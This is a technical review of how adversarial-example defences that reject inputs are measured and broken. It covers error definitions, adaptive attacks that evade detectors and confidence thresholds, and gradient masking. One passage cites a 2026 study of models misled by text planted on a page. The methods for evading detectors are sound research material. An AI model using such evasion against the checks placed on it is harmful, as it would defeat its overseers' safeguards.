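The terms "true positive" and "false positive" often cause confusion because papers define a positive differently. For Stutz and colleagues, a positive is a clean picture with a correct label, so their 99% true positive rate means that 1% of such pictures are rejected, and their false positives are missed attacks. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, a positive is an input that the detector flags as adversarial, so a false positive is a rejected clean picture. A false positive rate of 5% would mean in the first paper that the defence misses only 5% of attacks, which would be excellent, but in the second it would only mean that the detector is set to reject 5% of clean pictures.

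Papers also differ in which pictures they attack. Carlini and colleagues point out that many papers, but not all, count an altered picture as adversarial only if the classifier labelled the original correctly. This choice can greatly affect the reported error. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Stutz and colleagues give a false positive rate of 47.6%, which counts only attacks on pictures that the network labelled correctly when clean. The robust error, which counts every accepted wrong label, is 62.7% for the same network and threshold.

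### Two robust error rates on the same 1,000 pictures

Stutz and colleagues define their confidence-thresholded robust error as

RErr(τ) = [ sum over pictures of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε with c(x + δ) ≥ τ of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ] / [ sum over pictures of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{c(x + δ) ≥ τ} ]

Here c is the confidence, τ the threshold, f the predicted label and y the correct label. The symbol 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The numerator counts the pictures for which some permitted change, including no change, leads to an accepted wrong label. The denominator counts those for which some permitted change leads to any accepted label.

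Tramèr defines the robust risk with detection as

risk = average over pictures of max over d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor "reject"}

where x̂ is the altered picture, d is the distance between it and the original, and f can also output "reject".

In an illustrative example, a system classifies 1,000 clean pictures. It accepts 940 with the correct label and 20 with a wrong label. It rejects the other 40, of which it would have labelled 10 correctly and 30 wrongly. An attack can turn 300 of the 940 into accepted errors, along with some of the rejected pictures.

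| Clean picture | After the attack | Pictures | CCAT: errors | CCAT: denominator | Tramèr: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | No accepted error | 640 | 0 | 640 | 0 |
| Correct, accepted | Accepted error | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Correct, rejected | Accepted error | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct, rejected | Always rejected | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Wrong, accepted | Already an error | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
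| Wrong, rejected | Accepted error | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong, rejected | Always rejected | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 342 | 982 | 360 |

CCAT's measure gives 342/982 = 34.8%, and Tramèr's gives 360/1,000 = 36.0%. The difference comes from the 18 pictures that the system always rejects. CCAT's measure excludes them, while Tramèr's counts them as failures because the system can't label them even without an attack.

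The two results are close only because the system rejects few clean pictures. Suppose a stricter system rejects 900 of the 1,000 pictures, whether they are clean or attacked. It labels the other 100 correctly when they are clean, but an attack succeeds on 10 of them. CCAT's measure would be 10/100 = 10%, while Tramèr's would be 910/1,000 = 91%. The robust error that Stutz and colleagues report is therefore informative only together with their 1% limit on false rejections. When a paper gives only separate rates for clean errors, false rejections and missed attacks, their sum is an upper limit on Tramèr's risk.

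Researchers estimate both measures by running attacks. Stutz and colleagues check the clean picture and the strongest altered version they found. If their attack were perfect, the result could be too high but not too low, since the denominator might miss a few pictures that the system would accept and label correctly after some other change. With a real attack, the numerator may also miss errors, so the result may be too low.

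The way researchers combine several attacks also affects the measured error. Both definitions use the worst change to each picture separately, so a picture fails if any attack succeeds on it. Stutz and colleagues ran seven kinds of attack on SVHN, with 84 restarts in total. The most successful single run gave CCAT an error of 23.6%, but taking the worst result for each picture raised it to 39.1%. For the adversarially trained network, the error rose only from 52.1% to 56.0%. A comparison based on the most successful single run would therefore have exaggerated CCAT's advantage.

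### Success-failure curves

An error rate at one threshold doesn't show what would happen at another. In *Evaluation methodology for attacks against confidence thresholding models*, Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed plotting two rates for every threshold. The success rate is the share of clean pictures that the system accepts with the correct label. The failure rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it accepts with a wrong one. The 1,000 pictures above give one point on such a curve, with a success rate of 94.0% and a failure rate of 34.2%. A stricter threshold might move the point to, say, 90% and 20%.

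Unlike a ROC curve, this curve reflects the classifier's accuracy. If a perfect detector is attached to a classifier that labels only 60% of clean pictures correctly, the ROC area is 100%, but the combined system's success rate cannot exceed 60%. The curve also treats clean and adversarial pictures separately and does not combine different kinds of clean error. By contrast, *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017) pairs the error on accepted adversarial inputs with a clean error that counts both misclassified pictures and correctly classified pictures that the system rejects. An operator who can tolerate false rejections but not wrong labels would need those two counts separately.

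A fair curve requires an attack that suits every threshold. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for testing defences, explains that an attacker who knows the threshold should stop working on a picture once confidence in a wrong label exceeds it, and use the remaining computation on the others. The best division of computation therefore depends on the threshold. If an attack could find the highest possible confidence in a wrong label for every picture, one set of adversarial inputs would be enough for the whole curve. With limited computation, the curve may make the defence look better than it is at thresholds the attack did not target.

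### Risk-coverage curves

Many operators can choose how many pictures to send to human reviewers. A useful plot for them shows risk (the share of accepted pictures that the system mislabels) against coverage (the share of all pictures that it accepts). On the 1,000 clean pictures, the system accepts 960 and mislabels 20 of those, so coverage is 96.0% and risk is 2.1%.

Suppose an attacker alters only the 322 pictures where doing so creates a new accepted error. The system then accepts 982 pictures, of which 342 have wrong labels. The risk rises to 34.8%, the same as CCAT's robust error, and the coverage rises to 98.2%. The rejection rate falls from 4.0% to 1.8%, so an operator who watched only that rate might think the inputs had become easier.

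*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021) describes attacks that worsen this curve by changing the classifier's confidence but not its labels. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack gives the 100 wrong labels the highest confidence. Accuracy is still 90%, but an operator who accepts only the most confident tenth of the labels receives only errors. In the paper's experiments with EfficientNet, an image classifier, about 20% of the most confident predictions were wrong under the strongest attack. The paper gives the example of a lender that grants loans only to the applicants its model is most confident will repay.

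*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applied the same measure to vision-language models. It tested a gate that accepts or rejects a model's answer based on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally. The gate's threshold allowed a 10% false-accept rate on clean images. This is yet another convention, because the false accepts are wrong answers to unaltered images. For the model InternVL3.5-2B on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, 73.5% of the accepted answers to clean images were correct. Under two attacks, this fell to 33.0% and 17.2%.

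The area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average risk over all levels of coverage, rose from 0.30 on clean images to 0.80 under attack. This area depends on the model as well as the gate. If an attack makes 80% of answers wrong, a gate that accepts answers at random also has an area of 0.80. Comparing accuracy on accepted answers with accuracy on all answers gives better evidence against the gate. At each of three thresholds, accuracy was lower on accepted answers in seven or eight of twelve combinations of model and dataset.

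### A charge for rejecting small changes

Both robust error formulas count rejecting an altered picture as a success, however small the change. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, object that rejection has drawbacks. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign, a person may have to step in and adjust the speed. Rejection may be the best option when the change is large, but a classifier should be able to read a sign that has barely changed.

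They therefore charge a loss ℓ(r) for rejecting a picture altered by an amount r. The loss is highest for a clean picture and never increases with r. They use two versions:

step loss: ℓ(r) = 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, otherwise 0

ramp loss: ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

With t = 2, rejecting a picture altered by a tenth of the budget costs 0.81, and rejecting one altered by half of it costs 0.25. With t = 4, the costs are 0.66 and 0.06. An accepted wrong label always costs 1. The total robust loss assumes that the attacker picks the most expensive outcome for each picture:

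total loss = average over pictures of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ 1 for an accepted wrong label, ℓ(‖δ‖) for a rejection, 0 for a correct label ]

In the example with 1,000 pictures, 360 already have a loss of 1 each, because the system either accepts a wrong label or rejects the clean picture. Suppose that, for 200 of the 640 pictures that were safe before, an attacker can force a rejection with a change of exactly a tenth of the budget. A ramp loss with t = 2 adds 200 × 0.81 = 162, so the average loss is 522/1,000 = 52.2%. A step loss with α₀ = 0.1 adds 1 for each of the 200, so the average is 56.0%.

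An engineer may not know in advance how heavily to penalise rejection, so Chen and colleagues recommend a curve that counts a rejection as an error only when the change to the input is within a fraction α of the budget. The curve gives Tramèr's risk at α = 0 and the standard robust error, in which every rejection is an error, at α = 1. In the example, it stays at 36.0% until α reaches 0.1, then jumps to 56.0%. If the loss for a rejection falls from 1 at no change to 0 at the full budget, the overall risk is a weighted average of the curve. For the ramp with t = 2, the weights are 0.19 before the jump and 0.81 after it, which again gives 52.2%.

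Penalising rejections of slightly changed images greatly increases the total loss of CCAT, which trains the network to lose confidence after very small changes. On SVHN, CCAT's total loss was 54.7% when only rejections of clean images were penalised, and 100% when the penalty also covered images changed by up to 5% of the budget. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 72.3% to 100%, while the loss of an adversarially trained network with a confidence threshold rose only from 50.0% to 50.1%.

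The budget in these two tests was 8/255. A change of 5% of that is 0.4 of one step on the colour scale, so an attacker could use it only where the system accepts fractional pixel values. The MNIST result does not have this limitation. With a budget of 0.4, CCAT rejected 1.82% of clean digits and succeeded on 75.5% by Tramèr's measure. Yet for 99.3% of digits, it rejected at least one version in which no pixel differed from the original by more than 0.02, or about five grey levels.

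How the loss penalises rejections can also reverse a ranking. Chen and colleagues' method, like Laidlaw and Feizi's margin baseline, rejects images close to a class boundary. On MNIST, when only rejections of clean images were penalised, its total loss was 3.9%, compared with 6.0% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, with a confidence threshold. Under the ramp loss with t = 2, TRADES did better, with 7.5% against 13.3%, because Chen and colleagues' method tends to reject more heavily changed images that TRADES can label correctly.

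Chen and colleagues' figures for CCAT differ from those in the original paper even when rejecting a perturbed input doesn't count as an error. Stutz and colleagues reported an error of 39.1% on SVHN, using CCAT's formula, a perturbation budget of 0.03 and a 1% limit on false rejections. Chen and colleagues reported 54.7%, using Tramèr's formula, a budget of 8/255 and a 5% limit. They attribute CCAT's weaker performance in their tests to stronger attacks, but comparing the two numbers doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the attacks and how much from the changes in measurement.

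### Choosing a measure for a deployment

An operator can choose a measure based on the decision it has to support. None of these measures accounts for how often attacks occur, which affects what share of rejected inputs are adversarial.

| Measure | Deployment question |
|---|---|
| ROC area | Is this score worth developing further, before anyone has chosen a threshold? |
| Missed attack rate at a fixed false rejection rate | If the fallback can handle a set share of clean inputs, how many attacks get through? |
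| CCAT's robust error | If someone attacks wherever an attack can succeed, what share of accepted labels is wrong? |
| Tramèr's robust risk with detection | For what share of inputs does the system fail either in normal use or under attack? |
| Success-failure curve | How many correct labels must the operator give up to prevent more accepted errors? |
| Risk-coverage curve | How reliable are the accepted labels if reviewers can take a given share of the inputs? |
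| Total robust loss | How much harm can an attacker do when forced rejections also cost money or time? |

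## Attacks that take the rejection rule into account

All of these measures depend on the attack used to compute them. A wrong label does harm only if the system accepts it, but many early tests of rejecting classifiers used attacks designed to cause wrong labels without also avoiding rejection. As a result, those tests found few errors.

### What an attack has to achieve

Against confidence reduction, the attacker needs high confidence in a wrong class. With a confidence threshold τ, the attack succeeds if

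max over k ≠ y of f_k(x + δ) ≥ τ

If τ is above 50%, satisfying the formula is enough, because a class with more than half of the probability is always the top class. At lower thresholds, a test also has to check that the predicted label is wrong. An altered image of a cat with 45% for "dog" and 50% for "cat" satisfies the formula at τ = 40%, but the system still labels it correctly.

Against a separate detector, the attacker has to meet two conditions at once:

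f(x + δ) ≠ y and s(x + δ) ≤ t

Here s is the detector's score, which is higher for more suspicious pictures, and t is its threshold. The classifier's confidence no longer matters unless the detector uses it. If the classifier labels an altered picture of a cat "dog" with 60% confidence, the picture is rejected under a 90% confidence threshold but gets past a detector that gives it a score below t.

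Carlini and Wagner showed that a tester can merge the two conditions, fooling the classifier and evading the detector, into one. They treated the detector as an eleventh output of the ten-class classifier, with the highest value whenever the detector would reject the picture. A successful attack then has to give one of the nine wrong labels a higher value than both the correct label and the detector output. For the attacker, a separately trained detector is therefore much like an abstain class.

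### Stopping at the first wrong label

Many attacks look for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, or stop as soon as they find one. The resulting input lies just across the boundary between two classes. A classifier might give an altered image of a cat 46% for "dog" and 45% for "cat", and any reasonable confidence threshold would reject it. That rejection is little evidence that the defence works, because the attack was not designed to raise "dog" to 95% and may not have used its full perturbation budget.

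Such an attack also makes detectors look more effective than they are. A picture that barely crosses a boundary often gets its old label back after a slight change, so a detector that filters the picture or adds noise can easily detect it. Carlini and Wagner tested a defence that blurs each picture by averaging every pixel with its neighbours. Blurring restored the correct label for 80% of the adversarial inputs that were only just misclassified. An attacker who didn't know about the blur had to make changes three times as large for the wrong label to survive it. But blurring is a fixed calculation, equivalent to one more layer at the start of the network. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the network with that layer included, the average change was no larger than without the defence.

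### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes, including the blur, and their results changed how researchers judge detectors. They re-implemented the schemes and tested them against three kinds of attacker, ranging from one unaware of the detector to one with full access to it. Even against the unaware attacker, six of the ten were much less effective than their designers believed, mainly because the original tests had used weak attacks.

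The abstain class of Grosse and colleagues did well at this level. Carlini and Wagner trained it on adversarial digits made with their own attack, and it detected 98.5% of new ones on MNIST. The network labelled half of the remaining 1.5% correctly. When they attacked the defended network directly, every attack succeeded, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. That is an increase from about 19 to about 21 grey levels per pixel, on a scale of 255, if the change is spread evenly over the 784 pixels of a digit.

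The attacker didn't need the defended network's parameters either. Carlini and Wagner split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, and designed the attack using only one of the networks. The altered digits fooled the other network 98% of the time, the same rate as for undefended networks, and the average change was 5.3, compared with 5.1 for undefended networks.

The results for three of the detectors show how little the unaware test predicts:

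| Detector | Dataset | Unaware attacks detected | Average L2 change without the detector | Average L2 change with the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain class | MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Second network on the classifier's activations | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Variation when activations are randomly switched off | MNIST | 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The abstain class added the least protection, although it had the best detection rate. The second network, designed by Metzen and colleagues, detected 81% of attacks but also rejected 28% of clean pictures. It had detected 99% of simpler attacks. Evading it took a change of 0.227, which is a third larger than 0.169 but still invisible.

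Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, was the most effective of the ten defences. On CIFAR-10, it detected 95% of attacks that didn't take the detector into account. It also made the change an attack needed about five times as large, though still too small for people to see. When Carlini and Wagner first designed an attack to evade this detector, it still caught 60% of the altered images. They found that their loss function combined quantities of very different sizes, so the search made little progress. With a better loss, 98% of attacks succeeded, so stopping after the first attempt would have led them to report that the defence worked.

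Some detectors relied on a quirk of the dataset. One checked for unusual weight on the rarest patterns of pixel variation. This separated clean MNIST digits from adversarial ones because the image border is almost always black in MNIST, and attacks had made it slightly grey. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border. A detector based on feature density also worked on MNIST, where evading it required changes large enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, the nearest adversarial input had a higher density score than the original image 80% of the time.

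By Carlini and Wagner's count, five of the ten schemes gave no extra robustness against an attacker who knew about the detector, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. An attacker could remove each of the traces proposed by then, so none was an unavoidable property of adversarial inputs, though this doesn't prove that every detector must fail. Carlini and Wagner recommended that anyone proposing a detector attack it together with the classifier, using a strong multi-step method, and test on more than MNIST.

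### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers tested almost none of the defences published by 2017 against adaptive attacks, about a third of those published in 2018, and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). To find out whether these tests were good enough, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading machine learning conferences and found attacks that reduced the accuracy of every one to well below the claimed figure. The designers of twelve of the defences confirmed the results.

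Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, not as a random sample, so their results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. They criticised how the defences had been tested and did not conclude that the underlying techniques are worthless. They needed no new attack methods, and in every case their attack was simpler than the one in the original paper.

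Five of the thirteen defences detect or reject suspicious inputs, and they show how a test that includes the detector can still go wrong. One of them trains a separate detector for each class and consults only the detector for the label the classifier chose. The original test tried to fool the classifier and all the detectors at once. An attacker who wants the label "dog" doesn't need to fool the detector for "truck", so this attack wasted much of its effort. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong class separately and tried to fool only the classifier and that class's detector, the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

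A loss function is called consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. The loss in the original test was not consistent, because a picture that fooled nine irrelevant detectors could score higher than one that fooled the single relevant detector. Even a perfect search for the highest value could therefore return a picture that the system rejects, so more computation would not fix the test.

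Another detector adds random noise to the picture and rejects it if the classifier's logits change in an unusual way. Standard attacks produce pictures that respond unusually to noise. Noise easily disturbs the label if the attack makes the smallest possible change, but after PGD it disturbs the label less than it would for a clean picture. Aiming for high confidence, which works against a confidence threshold, can therefore fail against a separate detector. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for altered pictures whose logits matched those of a genuine picture from another class. This reduced the defence's accuracy to 17%, and to 0% when the attack also allowed for the randomness of the noise.

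A complicated defence can also have a single weak part that is easy to miss. One of the thirteen defences computed four quantities for each class, combined them into a score and rejected pictures with unusual scores. The original attack targeted all four at once and failed even when it could make large changes. Tramèr and colleagues found that only one of the four had much influence on the result. They reduced accuracy to 1% by targeting that one and matching the scores of clean pictures.

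Training on weak attacks can also make a defence less robust. Several papers combined a new defence with adversarial training and claimed the benefits of both. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training often failed to find adversarial inputs, so the network never learned to handle them.

They warned against turning their own attacks into a standard checklist, since for any fixed attack someone can build a defence that stops only that attack. AutoAttack, the usual automated test for classifiers, has the same limit, and it can't be applied directly to many defences that detect adversarial inputs. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* reported in 2021 that four newer detectors also failed once an attack properly accounted for both the classifier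 and the detector.

### Searching for the most confident error

Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed MaxConfidence, a test for defences that use confidence thresholds. It attacks each picture once for every wrong class (nine times on CIFAR-10) to maximise that class's probability, then keeps the most confident result. If the highest probability found for a wrong class is 85%, the picture counts as an error at every threshold up to 85%.

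No real attack finds every error, and different attacks find different ones. *New CleverHans Feature* gives an extreme example with 100 pictures and 100 attacks, in which each attack fools the model on just one picture, different for each attack. The model's error rate is 1% under every attack, so a paper that reported only the most successful attack would give 1%. An attacker who tries every attack on each picture would succeed on all 100 pictures.

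The note applies this to MaxConfidence on an MNIST network with a budget of 0.3. A search with 1,000 steps was stronger than one with 40. Combining both searches with random noise made the attack slightly stronger, and repeating the searches from several starting points strengthened it further.

Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with attacks that, like MaxConfidence, try to maximise the model's confidence in a wrong class. Their main attack, which CCAT also trains against, covers all the wrong classes in one search, whereas MaxConfidence runs a separate search for each. On SVHN, CCAT's threshold was about 60%. Only one class can have a probability that high, so an attack succeeds whenever the highest wrong-class probability passes the threshold.

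The seven kinds of attack behind CCAT's worst-case figure included some that see only the network's outputs, and the ordinary attack that lowers the probability of the correct class. Over 84 restarts, these were the robust error rates on SVHN after thresholding:

| Network | Five best single runs | Worst case over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 52.1%, 52.0%, 51.9%, 51.6%, 51.4% | 56.0% |
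| CCAT | 23.6%, 13.7%, 13.6%, 12.6%, 12.5% | 39.1% |

One run against the adversarially trained network finds about 93% of the errors that all the runs find together. The best run against CCAT finds about 60%, and the second best about 35%.

### A harder target or an unfinished search

Stutz and colleagues take the difference as a sign that CCAT is harder to attack. It is harder in the sense that an attacker with time for only one run gets an accepted error on 23.6% of pictures instead of 52.1%. They also found that attacks needed up to 1,000 steps against CCAT but only 200 against adversarial training.

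Judging by the same numbers, the search against CCAT probably wasn't finished. Few errors are likely to remain undiscovered when nearly every run finds the same ones, but when each run finds only some of them, an 85th run or an eighth kind of attack could well find more. Both 39.1% and 56.0% are lower limits on the true error, but CCAT's is probably looser, so its real advantage may be smaller than the 17 points between them. The result would be more convincing if a plot of the combined error against the number of restarts flattened well before the 84th restart.

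An attack search that stops too early can make vulnerable pictures look safe. One example is a defence from the thirteen of 2020, a group of networks trained to make different errors and tested on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01. The original test used ten steps per attack and reported 48% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, and accuracy fell to 26%. It fell to 10% with 250 steps, to 7% with three attempts per picture, and to 0% when they used a different attack on the remaining pictures.

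Chen and colleagues later reported a figure of 54.7% for CCAT on SVHN, which points in the same direction, though they also changed the budget, the error formula and the rejection limit.

Whether a difficult search protects a model depends on the attacker. *New CleverHans Feature* notes that a white-box attacker can run every attack on a private copy of the model and submit only the picture that works. The operator never sees the failed attempts, and the extra restarts take only computing time. The difficulty helps more if the attacker must quickly alter a picture they didn't know in advance.

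### Recognising gradient masking

A search can also fail because the gradients are misleading. Gradient-based attacks choose each step according to how small changes to the pixels affect the network's output. If the output is flat, jumps abruptly or varies at random, the gradient may not point towards an adversarial input even when one is nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined the nine defences at one major conference that claimed white-box security without a mathematical proof. They found that seven relied on gradient masking, and they developed attacks to get around it.

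One of the defences in the 2020 study was designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the picture can change which activations are kept and abruptly alter the output. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with this defence appeared to keep 50.0% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues estimated a smoother gradient by averaging over 20,000 small changes to the picture, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%. The defence had made the network less robust than adversarial training alone would have.

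Several patterns in the results can reveal gradient masking. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step. An attack that uses gradients should beat one that uses only the model's outputs, and should certainly beat random noise. The error should rise as the perturbation budget grows. If any of these expectations fails, the gradient-based attack is missing errors.

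Testing a defence with a very large perturbation budget is another way to check its reported accuracy. One of the thirteen papers reported almost 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, on pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier gives that grey picture a single label, which is right for only one class in ten, so its true accuracy under attack can't exceed 10%.

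This argument needs adjusting for a classifier that can reject inputs, because it could correctly refuse to label a grey picture. But if the budget covers the whole range of pixel values, the attacker can replace a cat with a real photograph of a dog that the system accepts. The error should then approach 100% for both designs. Tramèr and colleagues used a check of this kind on a detector for speech recognition. In the detector's original test, the attack sometimes failed even though the size of the change was unlimited, from which they concluded that the attack contained a mistake. The corrected attack always succeeded, with a median change of 46 units compared with 41 for the undefended system.

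CCAT passes some of these checks. The most effective single attack against it used gradients, and on SVHN its error rose from 39.1% to 53.1% when the budget doubled. The gap between runs is less reassuring, because the most successful run, which started from the unaltered image, beat the next best by almost ten points. CCAT's training may explain this gap. It makes the output almost flat near the edge of the budget, so the gradient is of little use to a search that starts from a random point there. If so, the feature meant to extend low confidence to larger perturbations also makes the defence harder to test.

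### Adaptive tests in 2026

Recent papers often include an attack aimed at the rejection rule itself. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* tests its gate, which accepts or rejects a model's answers, with two attacks. One was designed to change the model's token probabilities and then transferred to the gate, and the other targeted the gate directly. The paper also counts the wrong answers that moved from rejected to accepted, which is the change an attacker wants.

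*Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that choose an action after reading a page with planted text. It starts with cases that a model gets right on the clean page. When the planted text leads to a wrong action, the paper records whether the model's confidence is low enough for a threshold filter to stop the action. A single attack success rate would count stopped and unstopped actions together.

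Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, tested a detector that compares a batch of inputs with clean reference pictures. It uses two signals: how widely the classifier's features are spread across the batch, and how the features of each picture vary when noise is added. The aware attacker changes the pictures to fool the classifier while reducing whichever signal the detector uses. These are the detection rates for batches of ten CIFAR-10 pictures, with false alarms limited to 5%:

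| Signal | Unaware attack | Aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| Both | 100% | 81.8% |

The response to noise held up better than the other signal against the aware attack, though it would have seemed weaker and unnecessary if only the unaware attack had been tested. With batches of 20, the combined detector caught 99.8% of aware attacks, but the perturbation budget was 4/255, half the usual size. An attacker can also hide a few adversarial inputs among clean ones. In a separate experiment with an unaware attack, detection fell to 35.0% when 80% of a batch of 50 was clean. An attacker could combine this dilution with inputs designed to evade the detector.

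Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, studied how to keep using a detector after the operator replaces the classifier. They trained the detector on attacks against the classifier alone, then tested it with four attacks aimed at both networks, on three datasets and with a budget of 8/255. This is a much better test than most detectors faced in 2017. However, all four attacks follow gradients, so the results don't show whether an attack that sees only outputs would do better, which would be one of the main signs of gradient masking. The longest attack takes 100 steps, a tenth of what CCAT required. Each attack adds together the aims of fooling the classifier and evading the detector with fixed weights, which can use too much of the budget on one aim. The main result is an aggregate ROC area, which doesn't give the share of images on which at least one attack succeeds at the operator's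 threshold.

Tests of confidence reduction also have a gap. Sournac and colleagues measured the accuracy of EV-AT, their evidential training method, with AutoAttack, which searches for wrong labels without considering an entropy threshold. A comparable test of the reject option would search for wrong labels with the lowest possible entropy and keep the worst result for each image over many restarts.

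## Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Researchers have had to break detectors one at a time, sometimes years after publication. Two theorems by Tramèr, posted in 2021 and presented at ICML 2022, convert a result for a system that may reject inputs into a result for an ordinary classifier, which must label every input but faces changes only half as large. Researchers know much more about what ordinary classifiers can do, so a reader can question a claim about a detector before anyone has found the right attack.

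### From a detector to a slow classifier

In both theorems, a detector is any classifier that can reject inputs. Under Tramèr's strict test, it succeeds on a picture if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every perturbed version within the budget.

Suppose a detector has an error rate of α on clean pictures, counting rejections as errors, and fails on a share β of pictures under attack at budget ε. The first theorem states that there is then a classifier with no reject option whose clean error is at most α and whose error under attack at budget ε/2 is at most β.

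The proof builds a classifier from the detector. The classifier runs the detector on the input and, if the detector accepts, returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all the pictures within ε/2 of the input for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that picture. If it finds none, it guesses.

Take a photograph x of a cat on which the detector succeeds, and let an attacker change it by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, it must label it "cat", because x̂ is well within the detector's budget. If it rejects x̂, the search cannot come back empty, since the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may instead find some other accepted picture, x′. By the triangle inequality,

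d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also within the detector's budget of x, and the only label the detector can give it is "cat". The classifier is therefore right wherever the detector succeeds. Its clean error is no higher than the detector's, because it copies every label the detector gives.

In a simple example, inputs are single numbers, and the clean inputs are 0, in class A, and 1, in class B. The detector labels inputs within 0.1 of 0 as A, labels those within 0.1 of 1 as B, and rejects all others. An attacker with a budget of 0.8 can move 0 up to 0.8 or 1 down to 0.2. Neither input can reach the other class's accepted region, so the detector succeeds on both.

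The slow classifier has to withstand a budget of 0.4. If it receives 0.35, which the detector rejects, it searches from −0.05 to 0.75. The only accepted numbers in that range are between −0.05 and 0.1, so it returns A. If it received 0.5, its search would include both 0.1 and 0.9 and it could return either label, but an attacker with a budget of 0.4 can't reach 0.5.

No classifier can withstand a budget of 0.5 here, because the attacker could turn both 0 and 1 into 0.5, which can have only one label. The detector withstands a budget of 0.8 by rejecting 0.5. A stricter detector that accepted only 0 and 1 would withstand any budget below 1. Rejection therefore helps, but it only doubles the size of the attack that can be withstood.

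### From a classifier to a slow detector

Conversely, the second theorem shows how to turn a robust classifier into a robust detector. If the classifier has an error of β under attack at budget ε/2, the detector fails on at most a share β of pictures at budget ε. The detector rejects a picture if the classifier gives a different label to any picture within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns the classifier's label.

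Suppose the classifier labels every picture within ε/2 of a cat photograph x correctly. The detector then accepts x as a cat. An attack succeeds only if the detector accepts some x̂ within ε of x as, say, a dog, which requires the classifier to label every picture within ε/2 of x̂ "dog". But the picture halfway between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier can't label it both "cat" and "dog".

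In the example with numbers, a classifier that switches from A to B at 0.5 withstands a budget of 0.4. Like the original detector, the construction rejects the numbers between 0.1 and 0.9. Unlike that detector, it accepts every number below 0.1 as A and every number above 0.9 as B, even those far from the clean inputs.

Tramèr states both theorems for any metric, but the second proof needs the halfway picture to exist. It exists under the L2 and L-infinity norms if pixel values can be fractional. It may not exist if distance is measured by the number of changed pixels, since no picture is halfway between two that differ in three pixels. A classifier that withstands one changed pixel can therefore be turned into a detector that withstands two, but not necessarily three.

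The second construction also lowers clean accuracy. The resulting detector rejects clean pictures close to a class boundary, so it labels a clean picture correctly only if the original classifier was robust on it. Turning RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 classifier into a detector for 16/255 would reduce accuracy on clean pictures from 93.68% to at most 73.71%, the classifier's accuracy under attack at 8/255.

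### The likeness to error-correcting codes

Tramèr compares the first construction to a standard method in coding theory. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver sees an invalid message and knows there was an error. To correct the message, the receiver picks the nearest valid one. This recovers 000 after one flip, since 010 is closer to 000 than to 111, but not after two, since 011 is closer to 111.

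In terms of error-correcting codes, a clean picture corresponds to a valid message, and an adversarial input to a message with errors. Errors can be detected as long as the noise can't turn one valid message into another, but they can be corrected only if the noise moves a message less than halfway to any other valid one. The designer of a code can choose messages that are far apart, but the designer of a classifier can't choose how far apart pictures of cats and dogs are.

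### Confidence thresholds are included

Neither proof depends on how the system decides to reject, so the theorems apply equally to confidence thresholds, abstain classes and separate detectors.

CCAT's output for an altered cat picture hardly contains the label, but the slow classifier from the first theorem recovers it by searching nearby for a picture on which the network is still confident. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues measured failure rates of 72.3% for CCAT and 50.0% for adversarial training with a threshold. If these rates are accurate, the theorem gives slow classifiers that are right on 27.7% and 50.0% of pictures at 4/255. By 2021, the best classifier trained without outside data was already right on about 79%, so neither result should raise suspicion.

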